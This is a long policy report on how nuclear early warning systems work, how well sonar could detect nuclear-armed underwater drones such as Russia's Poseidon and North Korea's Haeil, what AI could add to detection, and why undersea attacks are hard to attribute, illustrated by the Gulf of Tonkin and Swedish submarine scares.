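# Nuclear early warning, underwater drones and the risk of automated false alarms

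## How does nuclear early warning turn a signal into a decision?

A nuclear early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, other sensors, computers and staff that a state uses to detect a possible nuclear attack and report it to its leaders. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which warnings reach leaders and orders reach the nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first early warning systems during the Cold War, initially to detect bombers and then missiles. Missiles have shaped the design ever since, including the choice of sensors and how many minutes staff have to assess a warning.

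A nuclear-armed underwater drone, an uncrewed vehicle that carries a warhead through the sea, fits that design badly. Most underwater drones are unarmed, but Russia has developed a nuclear-armed one, Poseidon. Such a weapon might cross an ocean unnoticed, or appear only as a faint contact that could just as well be something harmless. Even after an explosion, investigators might struggle to identify who sent it. Automated systems judging such weak evidence could miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Following an ordinary missile warning from start to finish helps show why.

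### The chain, from plume to president

Most of what outsiders know is about the American system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

A ballistic missile burns its motors for the first few minutes of flight, and the exhaust plume is bright in the infrared. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, in very high orbits, detect that heat, and the system compares it with the signatures of earlier launches, though the match is never perfect. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, explained that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar infrared readings, so staff must evaluate many detections that prove harmless.

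Next, large fixed radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the American coasts detect the missile as a solid object once it climbs above their horizon. By then, or soon after, its motors have burned out and gravity determines its path. A computer can therefore use radar tracking of part of that path to calculate where the missile came from and where it will land. The U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* describes the operation as semi-automatic, with trained personnel making the final check on whether a warning is valid.

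Both streams of data feed a network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment. Its workings are partly public because Hayes obtained a redacted 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, and annotated it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). The manual divides the work into three jobs. Detection means picking a real event out of background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means deciding whether the event threatens anyone the United States cares about. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

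At that point officers take over. The central post belongs to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD director contacts the sensor sites to check the launch while the Pentagon opens a conference call between command posts. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of call. First, duty officers hold a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If the NORAD commander thinks there may be a threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, join a threat assessment conference, and preliminary steps to protect the forces begin. The president joins at the third level, the missile attack conference.

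Conferences become much rarer at each level of the warning chain. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences, the next level up. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level above that. The chain therefore works mainly as a filter, and its staff spend nearly all their time dismissing signals.

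If a warning passed the filter, the defence secretary and military leaders would give the president an assessment and a set of options. The president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a companion paper on launch authority. To give the order, the president chooses a plan, proves their identity with a personal code and passes the instruction to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.

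### How long it takes, and what machines already do

A long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that. All the steps above must happen within the flight time for the president to have the option of responding before impact. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a submarine attack, the president would presumably have even less. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine missiles could arrive first and destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might stop working before the land-based missiles behind them arrived.

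Exact detection times for American satellites are hard to find, but the Pentagon has disclosed more about China's. According to Andrew Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, China's satellites detect a launch in about 90 seconds, an alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre, and ground radars then corroborate it.

Speeds like these require automation, and a good deal is already in use. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists alerts that computers generate when data cross a preset threshold, algorithms that characterise the threat, software that lays out options for leaders, and programs that compose the coded launch message once a human has decided. Most of this technology is old. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes rule-based software, in use since the Cold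 War, that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. Present systems still rely on people to interpret the data and assess the threat, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Newer AI projects target the same early steps as the rule-based software.

### Four kinds of error

A warning system can go wrong in four ways that matter for underwater weapons.

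- A **false alarm** is a warning of an attack that is not happening.
- A **missed attack** is a real attack that the system does not report.
- **Misclassification** is a mistake about what kind of object or event caused a signal.
- **Misattribution** is a mistake about which state or group was responsible.

A classification error can cause a false alarm. In October 1979, a radar on the American west coast picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a report of a missile launch and its impact point. The radar was working and had detected a real object, but the object was misclassified. Classification can also be wrong about whether a weapon carries a nuclear payload. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, finds such mistakes most likely where nuclear and non-nuclear weapons look alike or where one delivery system can carry either.

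The Strategic Command manual has its own terms for most of these errors. Crews who warn of shorter-range missiles in a particular region can commit a "false report", a "mission failure" (a missed launch), an "event mistyping" or a "double release", which means reporting one missile twice. Hayes's list doesn't include naming the wrong sender. This omission is understandable for missiles, since the launch point usually identifies the sender, and the crews' first spoken report includes the country nearest to that point.

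False alarms and missed attacks pull against each other. Suppose a computer scores every event for its resemblance to an attack. Harmless events score 0 on average and real attacks score 2, and both scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Share of real attacks missed |
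|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 50% |
| 1 | 159 | 16% |
| 0 | 500 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, because the signals from the two overlap. According to the manual, crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero.

Setting the threshold means judging which mistake is worse, and the American military has judged this differently for different missions. Regional commanders face missiles with short flight times, so they have adopted "assured" warning, the manual's term for warning that puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For attacks on North America, the manual requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this requirement is often misleading, if not delusional, because real information usually arrives degraded. The threshold can also shift in a crisis, when the site commander may let a regional crew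 release a warning message with one action instead of the two separate actions required in peacetime.

### Independent confirmation

The main defence against false alarms is to require agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, which military writers call dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight glinting off a cloud may trigger a false detection by the satellite but should not appear on radar. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American rule is to issue an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. Practice may be a little looser. In *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Peter Hays (not Peter Hayes) allows that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president.

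Requiring two sensors to agree before an alarm goes out reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. For two sensors like the one in the table, each with its threshold at 1 and with unrelated errors, false alarms drop from 159 per 1,000 harmless events to about 25. Missed attacks rise from 16% to 29%, because a miss by either sensor now blocks the alarm. Adding the two scores together and applying a single threshold to the total can bring both error rates down to about 8%, which is why sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one assessment, is attractive. All of these gains depend on the errors being unrelated. Two satellites of the same type can locate a plume more precisely than one, but the same glare may cause errors in both, and a fault in a shared computer downstream can corrupt the output of every sensor at once.

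### Launch on warning and second strike

The harm a false alarm can do depends on what leaders plan to do with a warning. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. It lets a country fire its vulnerable silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, but it is dangerous because the decision rests wholly on the warning system. The National Security Archive (2019) traces how Bruce Blair and other insiders came to fear an accidental launch after a warning failure.

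The alternative is to rely on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive an attack. Submarines at sea and bombers already in the air can provide it, and a president who trusts them can wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt option reply that having it does not oblige anyone to use it, that it strengthens deterrence, and that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Their argument depends heavily on the last claim, which is a prediction about how one person would behave in under ten minutes.

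American policy on when to launch is deliberately vague. Hays writes that the plans contain elements of launching once warning is unambiguous, waiting for the first explosions and riding out the whole attack, but that it is unclear which of these they centre on. China seems to be moving toward launching on warning. The Washington Times (2025), citing the Pentagon document that Erickson summarises, reports that Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in rapid succession in December 2024, a skill that a counterstrike on warning requires. Acton had counted only the United States and Russia as able to begin a nuclear response before incoming weapons explode.

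Secrecy limits how much of this outsiders can check. The sensor types, the order of the steps, the conference levels and the principle of confirmation are public. Part of the 2011 manual is also public, but censors removed its ten measures of warning performance, and newer procedures may have replaced the manual. Hayes found no current public count of events to compare with the figures from around 1980. According to Hays, the rules for certifying components as fit for nuclear command are classified. One of Blair's studies of launch on warning was so highly classified that the National Security Archive has been unable to find it.

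### The same chain under water

An underwater drone evades the warning system at the first step. It needs no rocket motor, so there is no plume for satellites to detect, and seawater absorbs radar waves almost immediately. The drone also does not follow a ballistic arc. It can turn, slow down or stop, so a short stretch of its track is not enough to determine its origin or target.

The automated sorting also fails for underwater drones because they don't fit the manual's definition of a missile event, which is a warning of a ballistic missile, surface-to-air missile, antiballistic missile, space launch or re-entering object. NORAD has a separate maritime warning mission, but the procedures Hayes describes are for missiles. He calls it "dubious" that a system with this focus can give early warning of drones and autonomous vehicles, even after modernisation. It is unknown whether a classified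 procedure covers undersea contacts.

Requiring independent confirmation from both infrared and radar guards against false alarms, but it also prevents an alert about a weapon that neither can detect. Undersea surveillance relies mostly on sound, and two hydrophones that pick up the same noise are no more independent than two satellites of the same type. The sensors that detect nuclear explosions might confirm the attack, but only after it had happened.

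If the weapon were an underwater drone, officers could still confer and a president could still decide, but they would not know how long they had. A drone travelling at 30 knots would need about 100 hours to cross 3,000 nautical miles, and it could then wait offshore. If leaders knew it was coming, they would have far more time than a missile allows. The pressure to launch at once should also be weaker, because a drone off the coast does not threaten missile silos in the Midwest.

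More time to respond can also add risk. Acton points out that doubt about whether an unlaunched missile carries a nuclear warhead can last much longer than a missile's flight, which gives a worried state time for responses it could not carry out in half an hour. A suspicious contact in the deep ocean would also allow time for such responses. A navy could hunt it, sink it or put forces on alert for days because of a sound that nobody had identified.

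## How well can underwater nuclear drones be detected?

Whether a navy would hear a nuclear-armed underwater drone, even without identifying it, depends on the drone. Russia and North Korea have both announced such weapons. Russia's Poseidon is very large and reactor-driven, and is probably loud at full speed. North Korea's Haeil, if it works, runs slowly on batteries, so it may be quiet but can only reach nearby coasts. Neither state has published noise measurements, so outsiders have to use each drone's size, speed and propulsion to estimate how far away sonar could detect it.

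### Poseidon and its submarines

The best physical evidence for Russia's Poseidon drone is a group of submarines that would have little purpose without it. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, an article on the naval analysis website Covert Shores, starts with the *Sarov*, which Russia launched in about 2007. The *Sarov* has no combat role but has a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long, and Russia paid for the submarine when it could afford few others. Russia also modified a larger submarine, the *Belgorod*, to carry the drone, and in 2014 it began building the *Khabarovsk* for the same purpose. These submarines would be an expensive way to bluff. The Pentagon evidently thinks the weapon is real, since its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed it as a nuclear delivery system under its earlier name, Status-6.

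Evidence about performance is much weaker and comes mostly from Russian officials and media. Vladimir Putin said in March 2018 that the drone could cross oceans at extreme depths, several times faster than any submarine, and called it "quiet", in the translation that PortNews published. On 29 October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it the day before. According to TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers' heroism*, Putin said that a submarine had launched the drone with a booster motor and that the drone's reactor had then powered it "for a certain period of time". He said this was the first test to include both steps. He did not say how long the reactor ran, and he gave no figures for speed, depth or distance.

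Outsiders could confirm very little of this. The Barents Observer's *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone* noted at the time that Putin did not say where the test took place and that it was not clear which submarine had launched the drone. Norway's intelligence service had confirmed a Russian test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile the week before but declined to comment on this one. Moscow gives no warning of such tests. Starchak (2026), in *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, reports that the Russian foreign ministry says current agreements do not require it to. He thinks the lack of warning could keep the United States on constant alert, whereas both sides have long treated tests of intercontinental missiles as a formality.

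*Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the *Khabarovsk* first went to sea on 17 August 2026. The report relies on a photograph from social media and posts on Russian military blogs, because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. The submarine was due to enter service in 2020, and Russia has never explained the delay. It can reportedly carry six Poseidon drones and will join the Pacific Fleet, which is building a facility for the drones. Work on a sister ship, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025, and Russia plans a third.

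Poseidon is still in testing. Experts quoted in an October report by the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* expected the navy to receive the *Khabarovsk* within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *核弹头+核动力！"波塞冬"鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026).

Published top speeds vary by almost a factor of two. Janes' *Russia completes testing of Poseidon thermonuclear torpedo* repeats a figure of 107 knots from Russian state media, while *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 110 kilometres an hour, or roughly 60 knots. The Covert Shores article considers 100 knots too fast and 70 plausible. The reported warhead yield varies even more. Russian media described a 100-megaton bomb in 2015, but later reports gave 2 megatons, which is still more than 100 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

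### Haeil

North Korea unveiled the Haeil in March 2023 and claimed that it could destroy ports and naval groups with a "radioactive tsunami". The public evidence consists of state media reports and a few photographs, which show a torpedo-like object with Kim Jong Un beside it, a blurred shape moving under water, and the plume of an explosion. 38 North's *North Korea's New "Unmanned Underwater Nuclear Attack Craft"* (2023) judged this evidence insufficient to prove that the weapon exists, but concluded that North Korea was technically capable of building one.

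Some of North Korea's claims about its Haeil drone are modest enough to be credible. One test supposedly covered 600 kilometres in about 41.5 hours, an average of 7.8 knots. 38 North compares this with the REMUS 620, a smaller American battery-powered drone that can cover 500 kilometres at 2.5 knots. With a range of 600 kilometres, the Haeil could reach South Korean ports and part of Japan. The claim that it could raise a tsunami is not credible, because outside experts estimate its yield at only about 10 kilotons, based on the warhead that North Korea displayed. An underwater explosion of that size would throw up as much as a million tons of radioactive water and contaminate several miles of harbour and shore.

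South Korea's military said in 2023 that North Korea's Haeil drone programme was at an elementary stage. According to DW's *North Korea says it conducted underwater nuclear drone test* (2024), North Korea claimed in January 2024 to have tested a new version, the Haeil-5-23, but nobody could independently verify the claim. Officials in Seoul again suspected that it was exaggerated or fabricated. They thought nuclear propulsion very unlikely, according to Frontier India's *Kim Jong Un's Radioactive Tsunami Flop*, because no country is known to have built a reactor that fits into a torpedo less than a metre wide. North Korea has kept testing other underwater weapons. In November 2026 it fired a high-speed torpedo that it plans to deploy in early 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026), but it released no specifications and did not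 link the torpedo to the Haeil.

| | Poseidon: Russian accounts | Poseidon: outside estimates | Haeil: North Korean accounts | Haeil: outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 107 knots, more recently 60–70 | about 60–70 knots | about 8 knots | about 8 knots is credible |
| Depth | "extreme" | reportedly 1,000 m | 80–150 m | no estimate |
| Range | intercontinental | 10,000 km or more | 600 km | 600 km, perhaps somewhat more |
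| Yield | 100 megatons, later 2 | at least 2 megatons | enough for a "tsunami" | about 10 kilotons |
| Readiness | tested in 2025, on duty before 2030 | not in service in January 2026 | deployment decided by early 2023 | elementary stage in 2023 |

### How far away can sonar hear a drone?

Navies find submarines mainly with passive sonar, listening through underwater microphones called hydrophones without sending out sound. Five quantities, all measured in decibels, determine whether a listener detects a vehicle.

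Source level (SL) is how loud the vehicle is at a distance of one metre. Transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones. Noise level (NL) is the background sound of waves, shipping and animals at the same frequencies. Array gain (AG) is the benefit of combining many hydrophones so that they favour sound from one direction and suppress noise from the others. Detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a contact. The system reports one when

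SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

Decibels are logarithmic, so 10 dB more means ten times the power and 20 dB more means a hundred times. Underwater decibels use a different reference pressure from decibels in air, so the levels below are not comparable to those of everyday sounds.

In an invented case, the background noise is 65 dB, the array gain is 20 dB and the detection threshold is 5 dB. The array reduces the effective noise to 45 dB, so the signal must arrive at 50 dB or more. Sound from a quiet vehicle with a source level of 110 dB can therefore lose 60 dB on the way and still be detected, while sound from a loud one at 140 dB can lose 90 dB. If sound spreads evenly in all directions and the water absorbs none of it, the loss is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres, or 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. The quiet vehicle is then detectable up to 1 kilometre away and the loud one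 up to about 32 kilometres.

That difference makes the quiet vehicle much more expensive to detect. Suppose a navy wants to guard a passage 640 kilometres wide with a line of identical listening stations. Each station can detect the loud vehicle within a circle 64 kilometres across, so the navy needs 10 stations. For the quiet vehicle, the circle is only 2 kilometres across, so the navy needs 320.

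In the real ocean, layers of different temperature and pressure bend sound and can trap it in a channel where it spreads only sideways. If the loud vehicle's sound were trapped this way after the first kilometre, the loss would grow by only 10 dB for each further tenfold increase in distance, and the vehicle would be audible at 1,000 kilometres. Layers can also bend sound away from the hydrophones and leave a nearby vehicle inaudible. Seawater absorbs high-frequency sound strongly but low-frequency sound only slightly. A storm or a busy shipping lane that added 10 dB of noise would cut both of the original ranges by about two-thirds. Any single figure for the range at which sonar can detect a drone is therefore only an average over very different conditions.

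### Speed and quietness

The 110 and 140 dB figures are not measurements of real drones, but the faster weapon is likely to be louder. A faster vehicle needs more power, so its machinery works harder. Water flows more turbulently over its hull, and its propulsor may cause cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form and collapse noisily. In one simple textbook model, the power of flow noise rises with the sixth power of speed. Doubling the speed then adds 18 dB, which multiplies the detection range by eight under the example's assumptions. No single rule fits all real vehicles, but they all get louder at high speed.

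Poseidon also carries a reactor. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), a study of whether missile submarines can stay hidden, lists the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion as one of the main sources of a submarine's noise. Engineers reduce this noise by isolating the machinery from the outer hull. A missile submarine, about 13 metres across, has room for this, but Poseidon, about 2 metres across, has very little. High pressure at great depth suppresses cavitation, so a deep-running Poseidon may be quieter than a shallow torpedo at the same speed, but it still seems unlikely to be quiet at 60 or 70 knots.

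The Haeil should be harder to hear, because it is slow and has no reactor. 38 North expects it to be quieter than North Korea's own conventional submarines, but does not know whether it is quiet enough to escape allied sonar. To cover its full range, it would also have to go undetected for almost two days. Its navigation would drift by up to 3 kilometres over that time unless it raised an antenna to correct its position, which might reveal it.

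### Is Poseidon undetectable?

Russian statements about Poseidon tend to merge the claim that the drone is hard to intercept with the claim that it is hard to detect. In 2025 Putin said that no existing method could intercept it. This may be nearly true, and the Covert Shores article calls the drone almost untouchable for current weapons if the reported speed and depth are right. But a navy can detect a vehicle that it cannot catch. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) went further and said that the drone's speed and depth make it hard to locate. Depth may help to hide it in some conditions, but speed mostly makes it easier to detect.

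*Killing KANYON*, another Covert Shores article (KANYON is NATO's name for the drone), argues most directly that Poseidon was designed to rely on speed and depth rather than stealth, taking a fairly direct route to its target. At 110 kilometres an hour, a 10,000-kilometre crossing would take about 91 hours, and the drone would make noise throughout. Even if it were detected, a torpedo chasing from behind could not catch it. The article therefore proposes dropping sensors and weapons on the seabed ahead of the drone, which requires early detection and a good estimate of its course.

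The best argument on the Russian side comes from Dmitry Boltenkov, a military expert, who told *Izvestia* that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start, and that it would also be hard to find at low speed. Both points are reasonable, since a vehicle that is switched off makes no machinery noise for passive sonar to detect. It is less clear whether the present Poseidon can wait like this. A leaked drawing suggests that it has no buoyancy system, though a separate version, Skif, is reportedly meant for launch from the seabed. A waiting drone would also stop being silent once it set off at speed. Putin described the weapon in 2018 as both quiet and faster than any ship, but it probably cannot be both at once.

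Navies could also watch the submarines that carry the drone. There are very few of them, and satellites can see them in port. The Barents Observer found from satellite pictures that the *Belgorod* spent longer periods away from its base in 2025. Western attack submarines have trailed Russian ones since the 1960s, so they might follow a drone-carrying submarine to sea, and Russian bases in the Arctic and the Pacific are close to the territory of American allies.

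But trailing is getting harder. The *Khabarovsk* has a shortened version of the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest missile submarines, which Stefanick thinks may be nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in its whole fleet in 2022. If a carrier submarine dives and its pursuer loses it, the navy has to search a large area for a moving target that may return to water already searched. In the standard model of random search, even a perfect sensor with no false alarms has only a 63% chance of finding the target after enough searching to cover the whole area once, and a 95% chance after three times as much. Satellite pictures of an empty berth would show that a carrier submarine had left, but not where it had gone or whether it had Poseidons on board.

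Other sensors fill only some of these gaps. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent object, and it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But others can detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect them. Submarines also disturb the water and the Earth's magnetic field. According to Stefanick, the magnetic effects are detectable only at close range, and there is no available evidence that radar can reliably find missile submarines moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean from the traces they leave on the surface. Poseidon is much smaller than those submarines, at about 24 metres long compared with about 170.

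### Whales, ships and survey drones

A navy worried about missing a quiet drone could lower its detection threshold. In the invented example, lowering it from 5 dB to 0 dB extends the quiet vehicle's detection range from 1 kilometre to 1.8 kilometres. This more than triples the area in which the sonar can detect the vehicle, but it does the same for everything else that is equally loud. Large merchant ships and blue whales can exceed 170 dB and are audible much further away than either invented vehicle.

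Random noise alone also causes false contacts. Stefanick writes that a sonar search of a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a target is present. At a million decisions an hour, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would give operators 100 false contacts an hour. Reducing that to one every ten hours would require a false alarm rate of one in 10 million, and therefore a higher detection threshold. Missile warning crews face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, but they look for a much brighter signal against a less cluttered background.

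Civilian underwater drones are adding to the clutter. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) describes 25 years of growth in civilian undersea activity. Oil companies, the main early customers, used remotely operated vehicles to build and maintain wells too deep for divers. More recently, motors, batteries, sensors and onboard electronics have become much cheaper, and manufacturers have released many new models. Most still need a human to steer or supervise them, and poor communications and limited endurance restrict what they can do alone.

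This traffic matters more for detecting a Haeil than a Poseidon. No civilian vehicle travels under water at 60 knots, so a Poseidon at that speed would stand out. A battery-powered vehicle moving at a few knots could be a Haeil, but it could also be surveying a pipeline or measuring water temperature. The REMUS 620 has about the range North Korea claims for the Haeil and can sprint at about the Haeil's cruising speed. A sonar system sensitive enough to detect a Haeil would also detect many of these vehicles, and someone would have to work out what each one was and who owned it.

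### What can AI add?

Machine learning suits part of this work. Neural networks can pick whale calls out of long recordings and sort merchant ships by the noise they make, because researchers have many labelled examples of both. The software can also monitor thousands of hydrophone channels continuously. Furgolle expects underwater drones to depend heavily on AI for detecting and analysing signals, although he says the move from automated to truly autonomous vehicles is still in its infancy.

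It is much less clear how far AI extends the range at which a navy can detect a quiet vehicle. In the sonar equation, a better algorithm lowers the detection threshold without producing more false alarms. A 3 dB improvement would increase both ranges in the example by about 40%, making the quiet vehicle audible at 1.4 kilometres. An adversary who made the vehicle 3 dB quieter would cancel the gain. Stefanick argues that no algorithm can fully make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas, because a weak enough sound leaves too little information in the data. He expects current signal-processing research to fall short of offsetting the quieting of submarines.

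The limit he describes applies to AI as much as to older software, but outsiders do not know how close existing sonar is to that limit. If navies still process their data poorly, AI could help a great deal. Navies keep their detection ranges secret, so a breakthrough might stay hidden for years. *Killing KANYON* predicts that seabed sensors that process data and share it with each other would tell targets apart better and raise fewer false alarms, but this prediction is based on a proposed design, not on tests.

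Official claims of success need the same caution. In October 2026 North Korea said it had used AI for target detection and guidance in a test of its Zam-2.0 torpedo (The Korea Times, *N. Korea conducts underwater test of new precision-guided torpedo using AI*, 2026). Even if this is true, guiding a torpedo to a nearby ship is far easier than using a network to search an ocean for a small drone.

AI would also have very few recordings of Poseidon to train on. Russia has tested the drone only a few times, and perhaps just once with the reactor running, so any recordings Western navies have are rare and secret. A classifier trained on recordings of thousands of tankers and no Poseidons may assign the drone to whichever familiar category fits best. Developers can instead train software to flag any unfamiliar sound, which might catch a new weapon on its first voyage. It would also flag each new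 model of survey drone until someone had identified it and added its sound to the library.

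## Can anyone tell what an undersea contact was, or who sent a weapon?

A navy that hears an unidentified sound in the sea has to determine whether something is there, what it is, whether it is nuclear-armed and whose it is. Each question needs its own evidence, and a confident answer to one does not settle the others. In 2014, for instance, the Swedish navy was certain it had detected a foreign submarine but could not work out which country had sent it.

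If a nuclear weapon went off in a harbour, the hard question would be who sent it. The size of the blast and the fallout would soon show that the weapon was nuclear, but the explosion would destroy most of the physical evidence about the sender.

### What answers each question, and how long it takes

The times below are rough estimates, based on the speed of sound in water and on past cases.

| Question | Evidence before an explosion | Evidence after an explosion |
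|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | Sonar contact: minutes, if the object is in range | Hydroacoustic and seismic records: minutes to hours |
| What is it? | Acoustic signature, close inspection: minutes to decades | Pattern of the sound, any wreckage: hours to months |
| Is it nuclear-armed? | Intelligence about the vehicle and its loading: days, or never | Size of the blast: hours. Radioactive debris: days |
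| Whose is it? | Tracking of the carrier, capture of the vehicle: hours, or never | Debris, old tracking records, intelligence: weeks, or never |

An acoustic signature is the pattern of sound that a type of vessel makes. Analysts can often count a propeller's blades from the rhythm of its sound, for example, and compare the result with recordings of known vessels. This works poorly for a new weapon that few navies have recorded.

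Tracking the carrier is more useful for attribution. If an attack submarine follows the *Belgorod* and hears it release a drone, the navy knows the type of weapon and its owner. But the drone is easy to lose after that, because at 60 knots it could be 2,700 kilometres away a day after its release.

Investigators can identify a weapon from its wreckage, but finding the wreckage takes time. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. A trawler dredged up parts of a torpedo seven weeks later, and a South Korean-led international team blamed North Korea 55 days after the sinking. North Korea denied it, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker. The *Cheonan* sank in shallow water, and the torpedo's warhead was conventional. A nuclear warhead would vaporise most of the vehicle that carried it.

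Sound from an underwater explosion travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so it reaches a hydrophone 3,000 kilometres away in just over half an hour. The network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty has 11 hydroacoustic stations, as well as many seismic ones. A deep explosion creates a gas bubble that swells and collapses several times, producing a series of pulses that helps analysts distinguish it from an earthquake. These records can show when and where an explosion happened and how large it was, but not who caused it. Even a good record can take time to interpret. When the Argentine submarine *San Juan* sank in November 2017, two of the stations picked up the sound, but analysts took about a week to report it and searchers took a year to find the wreck.

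Radioactive debris shows whether an explosion was nuclear and whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, and it gives some clues to the design. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the United States collected air samples within two days and publicly confirmed after a week that the explosion was nuclear, but everyone already knew who was responsible. To identify an unknown sender, investigators would have to compare the debris with samples or detailed knowledge of each suspect's material, which they may not have. After an underwater explosion, much of the debris would stay in the water, so ships would have to collect it from a contaminated area.

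Intelligence, such as an intercepted order or an informant's report, can help answer all four questions. It might arrive within minutes or not for decades, and it can be wrong.

### A battle with no enemy

All of these problems except the nuclear one occurred together in the Gulf of Tonkin, off Vietnam, in August 1964. North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. It was dark and stormy, and each ship had a broken radar. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), the ships reported more than 20 torpedoes in about three hours and fired 372 shells. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew low over the scene for more than 90 minutes, saw no enemy boats.

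Hanyok explains the torpedo reports in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. A radar contact seemed to turn sharply about 6,000 yards away, and officers on the *Maddox* thought it was turning after firing a torpedo. The sonar crews were then told to listen for torpedoes. Both ships began swerving at high speed, and with each turn the *Maddox*'s sonar picked up the noise of the ship's own propellers reflecting off its rudders, which the operators took for more torpedoes. The *Turner Joy*'s sonar detected no torpedoes all night.

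The radar report had primed the sonar operators and caused the manoeuvres that produced the noise, so the sonar did not independently confirm the radar. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation because radar and sonar work on different physical principles.

Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, soon had doubts and recommended a "complete evaluation before any further action". President Johnson nevertheless approved air strikes within three hours of the end of the supposed battle. Officials in Washington were still looking for proof and thought they had found it in an intercepted North Vietnamese message that seemed to describe the fighting. Hanyok found that the NSA had combined two unrelated messages into one translation. Two of the five reasons that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed for believing the attack had happened came from this translation.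 North Vietnam's navy had in fact spent the night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August.

Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August, which opened the way to full American involvement in the Vietnam War. The public did not see most of the intelligence record until 2005 and 2006. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply to Hanyok, accepted that he had argued convincingly that there was no second attack. Motives are still disputed. Hanyok found that the reports to officials left out almost 90% of the relevant intercepts, but he thinks the staff responsible were trying to support the navy's account, not conspiring. The Naval Institute article accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence.

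### Mink, herring and real submarines

Sweden's mistakes lasted much longer. During the 1980s its armed forces reported repeated intrusions by foreign submarines, and underwater sounds were an important part of the evidence, including one known as "compressed cavitation". In July 1994 the military made an observation with a new detection system, and the investigation that followed traced this sound to swimming mink. *Minkar eller ubåtar i den svenska ubåtsjakten* (Brändström, 2000), a Swedish study of the affair, reports that the discovery led to the revision of many earlier assessments.

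Brändström distinguishes this from another disputed noise, the "typical sound", which nobody had yet explained. The biologist Magnus Wahlberg later listened to the navy's recordings and thought they sounded like frying bacon. He connected them with herring, which release gas from their swim bladders through an opening near the anus, according to IFLScience's *For 15 Years Sweden Thought Enemy Submarines Were Invading Its Territory*. Wahlberg and Westerberg (2003), in *Sounds produced by herring (Clupea harengus) bubble release*, measured the noise in a pressure chamber and at sea. Each release makes a series of 7 to 50 pulses that lasts at most about an eighth of a second. A single fish is very quiet (about 73 dB), but 10,000 releasing gas at once would produce about 113 dB, slightly more than the quiet vehicle in the earlier sonar example.

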